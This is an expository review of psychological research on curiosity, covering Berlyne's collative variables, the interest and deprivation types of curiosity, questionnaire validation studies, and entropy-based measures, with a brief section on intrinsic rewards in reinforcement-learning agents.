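# What arouses curiosity: novelty, conflict, uncertainty and complexity in psychology and in artificial agents

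## What curiosity is and how it is measured

Curiosity is a desire for information that need not serve any other purpose. Someone who interrupts dinner to look up the population of Mongolia, with no practical use for the figure, is curious in this sense. Psychologists have studied curiosity since the end of the nineteenth century, in infants, adults and animals as different from humans as octopuses. Computer scientists have since built versions of it into programs that learn by trial and error. Much of this work is about why some objects and questions arouse curiosity and others do not.

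Most current definitions of curiosity specify a motive. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes the common view that curiosity is internally motivated information-seeking. A gambler who pays a small fee to learn a bet's outcome before placing it also seeks information, but does so to win money. The economist and psychologist George Loewenstein, quoted in Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016), finds it puzzling that people feel a strong pull toward information that "confers no extrinsic benefit." According to van Schijndel and Jansen (2025), a definition broadly accepted among researchers on children's learning adds that the curious person wants to close a gap in what they know.

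Writers disagree about whether curiosity is a desire for information or for knowledge. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, observes that some researchers use both words in one definition without explaining how they relate, and argues that the desire is for knowledge. Experimenters usually don't need to settle this, because an answer to a question provides both.

### Curiosity and its neighbors

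Curiosity is a desire for missing information, and it subsides once the person has that information. Interest is engagement with a subject, and it can continue after any particular question is answered. A keen gardener, for example, still enjoys roses after learning what blackspot is.

Sensation seeking is a taste for intense or varied experience, whether or not it is informative; a person can still enjoy the hundredth ride on the same roller coaster. Daniel Berlyne, the Toronto psychologist whose experiments shaped the modern field, made a similar distinction. In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*, Berlyne (1970) reserves the word "curiosity" for the discomfort of lacking information. He attributes an animal's search for stimulation, regardless of content or source, to other motives. Many later psychologists use the word "curiosity" more broadly.

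Information search for gain is harder to separate from curiosity. Researchers study it with "bandit" tasks, named after slot machines, in which a person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown and variable payoffs. Trying an unfamiliar option usually means giving up some payoff now for a chance of more later. Kidd and Hayden report that people explore more when they have more choices left to make, as anyone who only wanted the money should. But when Wittmann and colleagues (2008) labeled the options with pictures, some familiar and some new, people tended to prefer the new pictures even though newness was unrelated to the payoffs, so gain within the task does not explain the preference.

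An observer often cannot tell which motive is behind a behavior. In an example from Kidd and Hayden, a child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may just like risk. A monkey that solves color problems for a chance to look out of its enclosure may expect to see something useful. Natural selection may also have favored gathering information in general, in which case the monkey's behavior serves a purpose the monkey doesn't know about. Kidd and Hayden therefore define curiosity more loosely, as "a drive state for information," and leave the motives to later research. That is sensible for a survey of the whole field, but it drops the distinction that makes curiosity puzzling, between wanting information for itself and wanting it for its use. The stricter definition still works when an experimenter can ensure that the information could not improve any decision.

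### From choosing responses to choosing stimuli

In the 1930s and 1940s, most theorists of motivation thought animals acted to meet bodily needs, such as food or mates, and to escape danger or pain. Exploration was hard to explain this way. Nagel describes a 1925 experiment in which rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to cages with fresh bedding and explored it before touching the food in plain view. In another, from 1931, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed an electrified floor to reach new territory. Berlyne cites evidence that monkeys shut in a box worked for up to 19 hours at a stretch to open a door and see the next room.

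According to *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), earlier psychologists presented one standard stimulus at a time and asked which response it would evoke. Berlyne instead asked which of several stimuli, all present at once, a person or animal would respond to. His question made attention itself the thing to explain, whereas in the older procedure the experimenter had already decided what the subject would attend to.

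In one of Berlyne's experiments, adults saw ten pairs of animal drawings, each pair for ten seconds. The drawing on one side stayed the same throughout, while the one on the other side changed every time. Over the trials, the adults spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the changing one. Neither was of any use to them, and no one could have predicted the result from any single drawing. Berlyne looked for the explanation in properties that depend on comparison, such as novelty and complexity.

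Three older families of theory tried to explain why people explore at all. Drive theorists such as Berlyne treated curiosity as an unpleasant tension that exploration relieves, much as eating relieves hunger. They disagreed over whether the tension builds up from within or an outside stimulus triggers it.

Theorists of violated expectation, notably Donald Hebb and Jean Piaget, held that people become curious when events contradict what they already believe. For example, people would want to know why a ball was rolling uphill because they expect balls to roll down.

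Competence theorists, following Robert White, saw curiosity as part of a wish to master one's surroundings. In their view, a child takes a clock apart to become competent with clocks.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) found none of these theories satisfactory and objected that they had not explained why people voluntarily seek curiosity out. The objection is strongest against drive theory, since readers pay for detective novels, and it would be odd to buy discomfort just to have it relieved. According to Wu's summary, Loewenstein judged that the other two families of theory fell short of a comprehensive account. For example, a person can wonder what is in a locked drawer without having had an expectation violated and without seeking mastery.

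### How researchers measure curiosity

Researchers infer curiosity from where people look, what they report, what they choose and what they give up to get information, though each of these can also have other causes.

**Looking time** suits subjects who cannot speak. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to infants of seven and eight months and recorded when each infant looked away for a full second. Infants who look longer at one pattern than another must be able to tell the two apart, so the method also tests perception. However, it does not show why an infant looks. High contrast, movement and faces draw an infant's gaze from very early on, and Kidd and Hayden note that whether such reflexes count as curiosity depends on the definition. Fear may also cause a long look. Berlyne points out that strange objects can provoke flight as well as approach, and that animals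 and people often waver between the two.

For other animals, researchers often record touching and handling instead. Glickman and Sroges (1966) put wooden blocks, steel chains and rubber tubing into the cages of more than 200 species of zoo animal and found primates the most responsive. Nagel doubts that the ranking reflects curiosity alone, because objects that humans select may suit primate hands. Among the mammals then classed as primitive, anteaters scored well because their tongues fitted into the tubing. Kuba and colleagues (2006) used a better control, offering octopuses both shellfish and plastic toys of similar size. Hungry octopuses handled the food more than sated ones did, but hunger made no difference to how often they explored the toys, which is good evidence that they had not mistaken the plastic for prey.

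Ratings are the simplest measure for adults. Kang and colleagues (2009) had people read trivia questions in a brain scanner and rate how curious they were about each answer. Such ratings track something real, since they also predict memory. Gruber and colleagues (2014) showed people photographs of strangers' faces among trivia questions, and people later remembered the faces better if they had seen them while very curious about an answer. But a rating requires introspection and language, and one number can cover quite different feelings. In Kang's study, curiosity went with activity in brain regions that respond when people anticipate rewards. Jepma and colleagues (2012) used blurred photographs instead of trivia and found activity in regions sensitive to unpleasant conditions. Kidd and Hayden take this contrast seriously but acknowledge that the second set of regions responds to many other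 things, so the scans cannot settle whether curiosity feels good or bad.

Measuring curiosity through **choices** requires no introspection. An experimenter can ask people which questions they most want answered, or let them press a key to see another picture. In preliminary work with blurred pictures, Berlyne and colleagues found that a sharp version of the blurred picture was a better reward for key-pressing than a sharp picture of something else. This comparison separates the wish to resolve a particular doubt from a general liking for clear pictures.

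Whether a person's choice of what to look at reflects curiosity can depend on how long they have already looked. Berlyne describes experiments in which people saw two patterns and then picked one to see again. They tended to pick the more complex pattern after a glimpse of a second or less, and the simpler one after three seconds or more. Berlyne's explanation is that the short glimpse left their curiosity unsatisfied, while the longer look had largely satisfied it, so they chose by taste. An experimenter who used only the longer exposure could wrongly conclude that complexity reduces curiosity.

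**Waiting or paying for an answer** shows how much a person or animal will give up to know it, and this measure can meet the strict definition. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let monkeys choose between two gambles, each with an even chance of a large or a small squirt of juice after 2.25 seconds. The only difference was that one gamble came with an immediate signal of the result. The monkeys reliably chose that gamble, even though the signal could not change the amount of juice or bring it sooner. By varying the amounts of juice, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found that monkeys valued advance information about a quarter as much as the reward it concerned. Similarly, some of Kang's participants paid for trivia answers that they could have had for free after the session.

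The amount a person or animal will give up for information is not a pure measure of curiosity. Kidd and Hayden report that monkeys gave up more juice to learn the outcomes of larger gambles, so the value of the information depended partly on the value of the juice at stake. Pigeons will choose an average of two food pellets with a reliable advance signal over an average of three without one. They may want to know the outcome, or they may have come to like a light that means food. Waiting time is also an imperfect measure, since a very curious but impatient person may leave before the answer comes.

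### Uncertainty and surprise in bits

To relate any of these measures to what a person knows, researchers need a way to quantify uncertainty. Berlyne took one from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In two experiments, people read literary quotations, each followed by the names of possible authors. Beside each name was the number of teachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly attributed the quotation to that author. People were more curious with three candidates than with two, and more curious the more evenly the teachers were split. Shannon's measure of uncertainty depends on the same two things, the number of alternatives and the evenness of their probabilities.

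Suppose that a prize lies behind one of four doors, each equally likely. The *surprisal* of an outcome is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it had beforehand:

surprisal = −log₂ p

For any one of the doors p is 1/4, so finding the prize there carries a surprisal of 2 bits. Two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would have located it. *Entropy*, the measure of uncertainty, is the average surprisal over all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

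H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four equally likely doors, this also comes to 2 bits. If a contestant opens two doors and finds both empty, two equally likely doors remain and the entropy falls to 1 bit. The drop in entropy from before an observation to after it is called *information gain*, and here it is 1 bit. The contestant can also calculate the expected gain before opening the doors. Half the time one of the two doors will reveal the prize and remove all 2 bits of uncertainty, and half the time both will be empty and remove 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1.5 bits.

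Surprisal and entropy are equal here only because the doors are equally likely. If the first door has a 97 percent chance of hiding the prize and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, but the surprisal is about 6.6 bits if the prize turns up behind one of the unlikely doors. A person who was nearly certain can therefore still be greatly surprised. Both measures also depend on what a particular person believes, so the entropy was zero for the quizmaster who hid the prize.

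The number of bits of information in a stimulus does not by itself measure how much curiosity it arouses. Nagel borrows the example of a television showing random static from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. By Shannon's measure, every frame is rich in information because nobody could have predicted its exact pattern of dots. But no frame helps the viewer predict the next, and people soon stop watching.

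### Intrinsic reward in artificial agents

The same quantities can steer a machine. In *reinforcement learning*, a program known as an agent acts in some environment, such as a maze or a video game, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behavior so as to collect more reward. The designer normally ties the reward to a task, for instance 1 for reaching the exit of the maze and 0 for everything else. An agent that never stumbles on the exit then has nothing to learn from. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, survey the remedy of adding an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience. It might be high in places the agent has seldom visited, or after events it failed to predict. In a common arrangement the agent then learns from a weighted sum:

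total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The designer sets β, the weight on exploration, and some agents have no task reward at all. When engineers call such agents curious, they are referring to how the program calculates its reward and the exploration that results, without implying that the agent feels anything. Wu also notes that most learning programs have a constant drive to learn and are built on the assumption that there is something to learn, whereas a person may lack the will to learn, or may be curious about something and still see that little can be found out about it.

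## The kinds of curiosity

Psychologists have divided curiosity into kinds in several ways, but these kinds may not be separate motives. Curiosity about birds and curiosity about trains have different objects, for example, but nobody thinks they work differently. A kind of curiosity is a separate motive only if it has its own causes, feeling or effects.

### Berlyne's two axes

Most later classifications start from Berlyne's, which has two axes. One runs from *perceptual* curiosity, the urge to sense something new or unclear, to *epistemic* curiosity, the urge to gain knowledge. Perceptual curiosity fades as the stimulus becomes familiar. Berlyne thought that people share it with other animals, whereas epistemic curiosity belongs mainly to humans. The other axis concerns direction. *Specific* curiosity is the wish for a particular piece of information, and *diversive* curiosity is a search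 for stimulation of any kind, usually out of boredom. Together the axes give four combinations:

| | Specific | Diversive |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptual** | Going into the kitchen to see what made a crash | Wandering around an unfamiliar market on a dull afternoon |
| **Epistemic** | Looking up who designed a bridge | Leafing through an encyclopedia for anything interesting |

In Kidd and Hayden's examples, monkeys show specific curiosity when they solve mechanical puzzles without reward, and rats show diversive curiosity when they prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze with no task to do. The rat example is less clear, because a rat that enters a new passage may want a change from the old ones or may want to find out what is in the new one, and it would behave the same way in either case.

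Berlyne also tied three forms of exploratory behavior to each level of curiosity. At the perceptual level, an animal can *orient* by changing its posture or adjusting its sense organs, as a dog does when it pricks up its ears. *Locomotion* takes the animal toward or away from the stimulus. *Investigation* changes the object, as when a child shakes a wrapped present.

At the epistemic level, a person can learn by *observation*, for example by watching a nest to see what the birds eat. Wu explains that *thinking* counts as exploration only when it produces something new, so remembering how to solve a problem does not count. *Consultation* means asking other people for the answer or reading what they wrote.

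These behaviors alone do not show which kind of curiosity a person has. Someone who turns toward a strange birdcall is orienting, but may also be observing to identify the bird. Berlyne's perceptual and epistemic kinds of curiosity differ in what the person wants, and a birdwatcher usually wants both to see the bird and to know what it is.

### Whether diversive curiosity is curiosity

Some writers deny that the diversive kind is curiosity at all. In *The Epistemic Value Of Curiosity*, the philosophers Schmitt and Lahroodi (2008) treat curiosity as a desire to know that arises when an object draws a person's attention and that then holds it there. A bored person who has not yet found anything to attend to cannot be curious in this sense, because they have nothing to be curious about. According to Wu, Schmitt and Lahroodi call the general desire for knowledge "inquisitiveness" instead. An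 inquisitive person becomes curious easily but is not always curious, just as an irritable person gets angry easily but is not always angry.

McNary (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by rereading Berlyne. Berlyne wrote only of diversive *exploration* and did not count a general search for stimulation as curiosity. Following an earlier reviewer, Langevin, McNary traces the phrase "diversive curiosity" to Day's 1965 doctoral thesis, whose results did not support the idea. Later psychologists took up the phrase and often credited it to Berlyne. McNary compared eleven curiosity questionnaires with Berlyne's theory and found that only one was even partly consistent with it. This is a fair complaint about how psychologists have cited Berlyne, but it does not settle whether diversive curiosity exists, since Berlyne could have been wrong to leave it out.

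Nishikawa, Kanai and colleagues (2026), in *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, defend diversive curiosity with a theory by the Japanese psychologists Hatano and Inagaki. In this theory, each person has a level of incoming information that suits them at a given time. Diversive curiosity starts when too little comes in, and the person gets bored and looks for something new and enjoyable, with no particular aim. Specific curiosity starts when a person meets information that is incomplete or does not fit together, and keeps searching for an explanation. A commuter might look around out of diversive curiosity because they have nothing to read, or out of specific curiosity because the station clock is running backward. Either kind can fail to arise, since people tend to turn away from too much information or too large a discrepancy.

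If Hatano and Inagaki are right, diversive curiosity has its own cause. In their theory, bored people seek information for its own sake, which fits the usual definition of curiosity and so offers a reply to Schmitt and Lahroodi. An experiment could test this by letting bored people choose between informative pictures and equally vivid but uninformative ones. People who wanted only stimulation would have no reason to prefer the informative pictures.

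So far the evidence comes from questionnaires. Nishikawa and colleagues gave an English version of a Japanese questionnaire to 687 students at the University of Sussex, and the answers fell into two groups, diversive and specific, as the theory predicts. In earlier research with the Japanese original, diversive scores had a correlation of 0.52 with a measure of fun-seeking, and specific scores had one of 0.31 with a preference for order. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are not linearly related, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.)

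Litman and Spielberger's older questionnaire, from 2003, also has a diversive and a specific scale, but these are harder to tell apart. Nishikawa and colleagues point out that, according to a theory Spielberger helped develop, specific curiosity should go with anxiety more than diversive curiosity does. But both scales had the same correlation with anxiety, −0.15.

The Japanese questionnaire seems to separate two tendencies better. But someone who reports looking for new and enjoyable things will probably also report seeking fun, so part of the 0.52 may come from asking similar questions twice. A questionnaire also can't establish that boredom sets off one kind of curiosity and incongruity the other. Researchers would have to test that with an experiment in which some people are bored and others are shown something incongruous.

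### Interest and deprivation

The psychologist Jordan Litman distinguished two kinds of epistemic curiosity by how they feel. *Interest* curiosity is the pleasure of discovering something new, and *deprivation* curiosity is the tension of not knowing something, which the answer relieves. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (2026) lists ten statements that researchers use to measure the two kinds. People rate how often each statement applies to them. "I enjoy exploring new ideas" measures interest, while a typical deprivation statement describes being unable to rest until one has found an answer.

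Litman's division partly overlaps with Berlyne's. Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022), in *Inquisitive but not discerning*, describe interest as a general wish to explore and deprivation as a more specific wish to settle an open question. But someone halfway through a detective novel who is happily looking forward to the solution has specific curiosity in Berlyne's terms and interest curiosity in Litman's.

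The two types seem to feel different. In *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, a review of research on the emotions that accompany curiosity, Noordewier and van Dijk (2020) conclude that wanting to end a lack of knowledge feels more negative than wanting to discover something. Which motive is stronger depends on the person, the subject and the gap in the person's knowledge.

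Litman, Hutchins and Russon's *Epistemic curiosity, feeling-of-knowing, and exploratory behaviour* (2005) tested whether the types also have different causes. In the study, 265 university students read 12 general knowledge questions and reported whether they knew each answer, did not know it, or had it on the tip of the tongue, meaning that they felt they knew it but could not recall it. They then rated their curiosity and could look at any answers they wanted. Students were most curious about answers on the tip of the tongue and looked at those most often. They were less curious about answers they did not know, and least curious about answers they already knew.

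The students had also filled in questionnaires about how curious they generally were. Those who were more curious about tip-of-the-tongue answers tended to score higher for deprivation, while those who were more curious about unknown answers tended to score higher for interest. This suggests that people feel deprivation curiosity when they almost know an answer and interest curiosity when they know little about it.

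However, tip-of-the-tongue answers aroused the most curiosity as well as the most tension, so a simpler explanation may be that there is only one kind of curiosity, which becomes less comfortable as it gets stronger. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the two types at equal strength. The students also sorted the questions themselves, so different students had different tip-of-the-tongue questions.

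### How far questionnaires separate the kinds

Most researchers assume that curiosity has several dimensions. *Dimensions, Measures, and Contexts in Psychological Investigations of Curiosity* (2022), a literature review, found that 78 percent of articles treated it this way and 14 percent treated it as a single dimension. Researchers test this assumption with *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If interest and deprivation are separate dimensions, the interest questions should form one group and the deprivation questions another.

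*Validity of the Interest-and Deprivation-Type Epistemic Curiosity Model in Germany* tested several possible groupings in samples of 395 and 191 people, and the two-group model fitted best in both.

The two-group model fitted less well in China. In *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave translated questionnaires to 723 adults, nine in ten of them students. The model fitted badly until the researchers removed two questions, one from the interest scale about enjoying abstract discussions and one from the deprivation scale about lying awake over conceptual problems. People tended to answer these two alike, apparently because both concern abstract ideas. A question's topic can therefore affect answers as much as the feeling it describes. Even without the two questions, the model missed one of the researchers' own standards for a good fit.

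Scores for interest and deprivation correlated at 0.51 in the Chinese sample. They share about a quarter of their variance, so they are related but far from interchangeable. The diversive and specific scales of a questionnaire on perceptual curiosity also correlated at 0.51. Some of its questions belong to neither scale, and answers to these correlated at 0.66 with the diversive scale and 0.54 with the specific one. Each scale was more closely related to these questions than to the other scale, which may mean that all the questions reflect a general perceptual curiosity.

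Tian and colleagues similarly found that a single common factor accounted well for the correlations among total scores on questionnaires measuring perceptual curiosity, epistemic curiosity, social curiosity and general exploration. This counts against treating perceptual and epistemic curiosity as unrelated traits. It does not rule out separate kinds of curiosity, just as running and jumping are different skills even though good runners are often good jumpers.

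Even the boundary around epistemic curiosity is unclear. Mussel (2010) compared it with traits that psychologists study under other names. Measures of the same trait should correlate much more strongly with one another than with measures of different traits, but Mussel found average correlations of about 0.60 within traits and 0.59 between them. If epistemic curiosity is that hard to distinguish from related traits, a questionnaire that divides it further needs strong evidence that the parts are distinct.

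The psychologist Todd Kashdan and colleagues went further and proposed five dimensions in 2018:

- **Joyous exploration** is close to Litman's interest.
- **Deprivation sensitivity** is close to Litman's deprivation.
- **Stress tolerance** is the ability to cope with the unease that new things can cause.
- **Thrill seeking** is a willingness to take risks for the sake of intense experiences.
- **Social curiosity** is a wish to know about other people. A revision in 2020 split it into an overt form, such as asking people about themselves, and a covert form, such as eavesdropping.

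Some of these dimensions are much more distinct from each other than interest and deprivation are. In the Chinese sample, joyous exploration correlated at 0.42 with deprivation sensitivity but only 0.04 with covert social curiosity. Stress tolerance had a slightly negative correlation with deprivation sensitivity (−0.13). A low correlation can mean that two scales measure separate kinds of curiosity, or that one of them does not measure curiosity. McNary argues that stress tolerance supports curiosity without being a form of it, and that thrill seeking, which can include illegal drug use and dangerous sports, does not resemble what Berlyne meant by curiosity.

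Later research fits McNary's view of stress tolerance. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* (2024) compared how curious people were about a room before entering it with how widely they explored it. More curious people explored more widely, and this link was stronger in people with high stress tolerance, which seems to help people act on their curiosity.

McNary also doubts the foundations of Kashdan's five-dimensional questionnaire. In 2018 Kashdan withdrew an earlier curiosity questionnaire, and part of its successor, because of problems with their validity. The five-dimensional questionnaire takes its social curiosity questions from a scale whose author had validated it partly against the withdrawn one. This history is a reason to test the questionnaire again, as Tian and colleagues did. The revised version's six groups of questions fitted the Chinese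 answers about as well as they had fitted the original English ones, though the fit was just short of the usual standard on some measures. This result supports the grouping of the questions, but not the claim that every group measures curiosity.

### Whether the kinds have different effects

The best evidence that any two kinds of curiosity differ comes from the effects of interest and deprivation. Zedelius and colleagues ran four online studies in the United States. In one task, 543 people read 40 statements about controversial topics and later had to pick them out of a list of 80. In another, participants rated their familiarity with names and terms, a third of which were made up.

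People with higher interest scores were better at telling old statements from new ones and real terms from invented ones. For each extra point on the four-point deprivation scale, people wrongly remembered about 5 percentage points more of the new statements and claimed to recognize about 6 percentage points more of the invented terms. People with higher deprivation scores also scored lower on one of two measures of intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one's beliefs may be wrong.

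In a second study, with 525 people, Zedelius and colleagues tested whether people high in deprivation had claimed false knowledge to look clever. They compared how participants rated themselves with how they rated others, and asked them to estimate their own scores on mathematics and trivia tasks. Deprivation was not associated with an inflated view of oneself. The researchers suggest instead that people high in deprivation are too ready to accept information of any quality. In the last two studies, such people were also more likely to find meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense, and in the final one they were more likely to believe false news.

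These results describe deprivation with interest held constant, so they apply to people whose restless wish for answers is stronger than their enjoyment of learning would predict. Most people who are high in one type are also fairly high in the other, and overall curiosity was unrelated to performance on the memory task. In the second study, deprivation was no longer linked to lower humility on the measure that had shown the link, and it was linked to slightly higher humility on the other measure. The false recognition of invented terms did recur, but the effect was about half as large.

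Schoolwork gives a similar but milder contrast. *Academic engagement mediates the association between curiosity and mathematics achievement* (2026) found that both types of curiosity were associated with better mathematics results among Chinese eighth graders. After the researchers accounted for how engaged the students were in their studies, only interest still had a direct link to achievement. Deprivation may therefore help mainly by making students work harder, although this kind of study cannot show whether the curiosity or the good results came first.

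Interest curiosity is not always more beneficial than deprivation curiosity. *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* (2025) found that people with more interest curiosity were more inclined to take risks in traffic, but found no such link for deprivation curiosity. An appetite for new experiences could explain both this result and the better learning. Deprivation curiosity, the wish to settle an open question, gives people no particular reason to take risks on the road.

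## Berlyne's account of what arouses curiosity

Berlyne proposed a short list of properties that arouse curiosity, such as novelty and complexity. He thought they all do so by making a person or animal start to respond in several incompatible ways at once. Exploring provides the information needed to settle which response is right.

Berlyne had a biological argument for this. The brain has to choose one course of action and suppress the others, and it needs information to do so. If it has too little, the competing responses interfere with one another, which is dangerous for an animal that must act quickly. A deer that half sees a shape in the grass, for example, needs to know whether it is a wolf or a log.

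### The collative variables

Berlyne sorted the properties that make a stimulus stand out into three groups. *Psychophysical* properties, such as brightness and loudness, depend on physical energy. *Ecological* properties, such as the smell of food, are linked to bodily benefit or harm. *Collative* properties depend on comparing, or collating, parts of a stimulus with one another or with memory. A siren's novelty, unlike its loudness, depends on whether the listener has heard one lately. Berlyne concluded that collative properties control exploration more than the other two groups do.

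Knight quotes a passage from Berlyne's 1960 book in *Incongruity* (1970) that explains the comparisons behind each variable. Novelty and change depend on how a present stimulus compares with earlier ones, while complexity depends on how one part of a pattern compares with the parts around it. Surprisingness depends on how an event compares with an expectation. Uncertainty involves several simultaneous expectations, and conflict involves several simultaneous responses.

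In Wu's summary of Berlyne, a stimulus has more **novelty** the less often a person has encountered it, the longer ago they last encountered it, and the less it resembles other things they have encountered. A stimulus can be novel by one of these criteria but not another. For example, the face of a school friend seen again after twenty years is novel by recency but not by frequency.

Berlyne also distinguished kinds of novelty. A stimulus has *complete* novelty if the person has never encountered it, *long-term* novelty if they have not encountered it for some days, and *short-term* novelty if they last encountered it a few minutes ago. It has *absolute* novelty if all its qualities are new to the person, and *relative* novelty if some are familiar. Most people seeing their first zebra already know about stripes and horses, so the zebra is only relatively novel. An adult would struggle to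 find anything absolutely novel.

Berlyne and Parham tested some of the criteria in 1968 by having adults rate the novelty of colored shapes. According to Knight, a shape seemed less novel if people had seen it recently, and more novel the more it differed from another shape they had been seeing. But the researchers found no evidence that the number of minutes since the shape last appeared mattered. Recency may therefore depend more on what a person has seen in the meantime than on how much time has passed.

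Three other variables often accompany novelty. **Change** is an alteration in a stimulus while a person is perceiving it. For example, a traffic light turning green is a change, but it is hardly novel. **Surprisingness** arises when one event creates an expectation and a later event contradicts it, as when a familiar light switch turns on a radio.

**Incongruity** is harder to define because later writers disagree about what it means. Sun and colleagues define it as something happening that a person expected not to happen, which is hard to tell apart from surprise. Wu says a stimulus is incongruous when it both creates an expectation and fails to meet it. But Wu's example, a person who is used to getting birthday presents and one year gets none, also sounds like surprise.

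Berlyne's article lists incongruity separately from surprise and illustrates it with drawings. Knight describes these as familiar objects with something altered, so that one part may mislead the viewer about the whole, as a lion with an elephant's head would. Both parts of the animal are visible at once, and the drawing is still incongruous on a second look, when it is no longer surprising. Connolly's *The Effects of Stimulus Incongruity on Children's Looking Time, Affect, and Labeling* defines a stimulus as incongruous when the observer's past experience makes its parts seem incompatible, which fits such drawings. When Knight asked college students to rate altered drawings, they rated those with a wrong part in the wrong place as the most incongruous and those with a missing part as the least.

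**Complexity** is the amount of variety in a stimulus. It increases with the number of parts a person can distinguish and with how different they are. It decreases when people perceive several parts as a unit. A chessboard has 64 squares, but their regular pattern makes it much less complex than 64 odd shapes scattered over a page.

**Uncertainty** is high when a person cannot tell which of several things will happen or how to respond. Berlyne measured it by listing the possible events, sorting them into classes, giving each class a probability and calculating the entropy. The result depends on how the events are sorted. The roll of a die has an entropy of 2.58 bits for someone who cares which of the six faces comes up, but only 1 bit for someone who has bet on an even number.

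**Conflict** occurs when a stimulus arouses responses that exclude one another. Some responses are incompatible by nature, such as walking forward and walking backward. Others become incompatible through learning, or because of limited ability, as when someone tries to read two books at once. Sun and colleagues list four criteria for the degree of conflict: how many responses compete, how strong they are, how close they are in strength, and how incompatible they are.

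### Experiments on looking

In 1957 Berlyne tested whether such properties hold people's attention when they have no practical reason to look. College students pressed a lever to see a drawing for 0.14 seconds. They could press as often as they liked before moving on to the next drawing, and they knew nobody would ask them questions about the drawings. They pressed more often for the more complex drawings.

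Knight points out that the students reported pressing only until they had identified the figure, so complex drawings may just have taken more glimpses to make out. This is consistent with Berlyne's theory, because several interpretations compete until the viewer identifies the figure, but it doesn't show whether complexity holds attention after that.

Berlyne's 1958 experiments gave people longer to look. Students saw two drawings side by side for ten seconds, one more complex or irregular than the other. The pairs differed in, for example, how many elements the drawings had or how regularly the elements were arranged. The students spent more of the time looking at the more complex drawing, and they did the same when Berlyne gave them two minutes with each pair. Knight notes that nobody asked the students when they had recognized the drawings. Still, two minutes is a long time to spend identifying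 a simple figure, so difficulty of recognition probably does not explain the whole preference.

Another experiment from 1958 began with a casual observation that one baby girl liked to stare at maps and newspapers. Berlyne showed pairs of patterns to 14 infants aged three to nine months and recorded which one each infant looked at first. In two of the four sets, the infants tended to look first at the pattern with the most internal structure. Infants of that age cannot read, so a learned association between print and useful information cannot explain the result.

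Knight objects that Berlyne's reasoning is circular. If psychologists call a drawing complex because people explore it, they cannot then explain the exploration by the drawing's complexity. This is a problem when experimenters rank drawings by eye, as they sometimes did, but not when they measure the property independently, for example by counting the parts of a pattern or how many times a person has seen it.

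### Conflict as the common element

Novelty, complexity and the other variables seem to have little in common, but Berlyne suspected that they all affect motivation through conflict, the simultaneous arousal of incompatible reactions in the nervous system. An unfamiliar animal may resemble several familiar ones and arouse the response to each. A surprising event requires a different response from the one the person has prepared. A lion with an elephant's head evokes two names, and a complex pattern draws the eyes to several places at once.

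In epistemic curiosity the conflict is between thoughts or beliefs. Berlyne called this *conceptual conflict*. He predicted that people would be more curious about familiar animals than obscure ones, the opposite of what we would expect if novelty alone aroused curiosity. He reasoned that a familiar concept has more and stronger associations, which can conflict. For example, most people have more beliefs about bees than about sea squirts, so a question about bees can contradict more of what they believe. Berlyne tested the prediction in 1954 by having people read a series of questions about invertebrates and mark the ones they most wanted answered.

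People were most curious about the animals they knew best. They were also especially curious about questions that surprised them or attributed an unlikely trait to an animal. Familiar animals may have aroused more curiosity simply because people care more about them, but that would not explain why unlikely traits aroused curiosity.

Berlyne's 1962 experiments with literary quotations avoided this problem because he chose the number of possible authors and how the teachers' votes were split among them. Curiosity rose with the number of authors and the evenness of the split. An even split between two authors has an entropy of 1 bit, an even split among three has 1.58 bits, and a 90-to-10 split between two has 0.47 bits. Berlyne assumed that conceptual conflict rises with uncertainty, so the results fit his theory, but they also fit a simpler theory in which uncertainty arouses curiosity without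 conflict. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the odds the same and vary how strongly people are drawn to each answer.

In their work with blurred pictures, Berlyne and his colleagues found signs that a sharp picture was most rewarding when it replaced a moderately blurred one. At that level of blur, people could begin to describe what they saw but could not yet recognize the objects, so many different guesses were possible, whereas a very blurred picture suggests nothing in particular and a slightly blurred one leaves little doubt. Berlyne also reported that the average size of the *galvanic skin response*, a brief electrical change in the skin of the palms and soles, increased with the degree of conflict.

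### Strength multiplied by uncertainty

Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, express Berlyne's idea as a formula:

curiosity ∝ mean strength of the responses × entropy of the responses

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The entropy calculation uses each response's share of the total strength as its probability. Suppose that three people hear the question "What is the hottest planet in the solar system?" and that the strength of each possible answer runs from 0 to 1. One person is torn between Venus and Mercury, another knows little astronomy and has five vague guesses, and the third is almost sure that it is Venus.

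| Possible answers | Mean strength | Entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each with strength 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 bit | 0.90 |
| Five, each with strength 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.32 bits | 0.23 |
| One with strength 0.95 and one with 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.084 bits | 0.04 |

The person with five vague guesses has the most uncertainty but is only about a quarter as curious as the person torn between two answers. As people learn about a subject, possible answers come to mind more strongly, which increases curiosity. But eventually one answer becomes much stronger than the others, so entropy falls and curiosity falls with it. Curiosity should therefore be greatest when people have partial knowledge. Researchers have found evidence both for and against this prediction.

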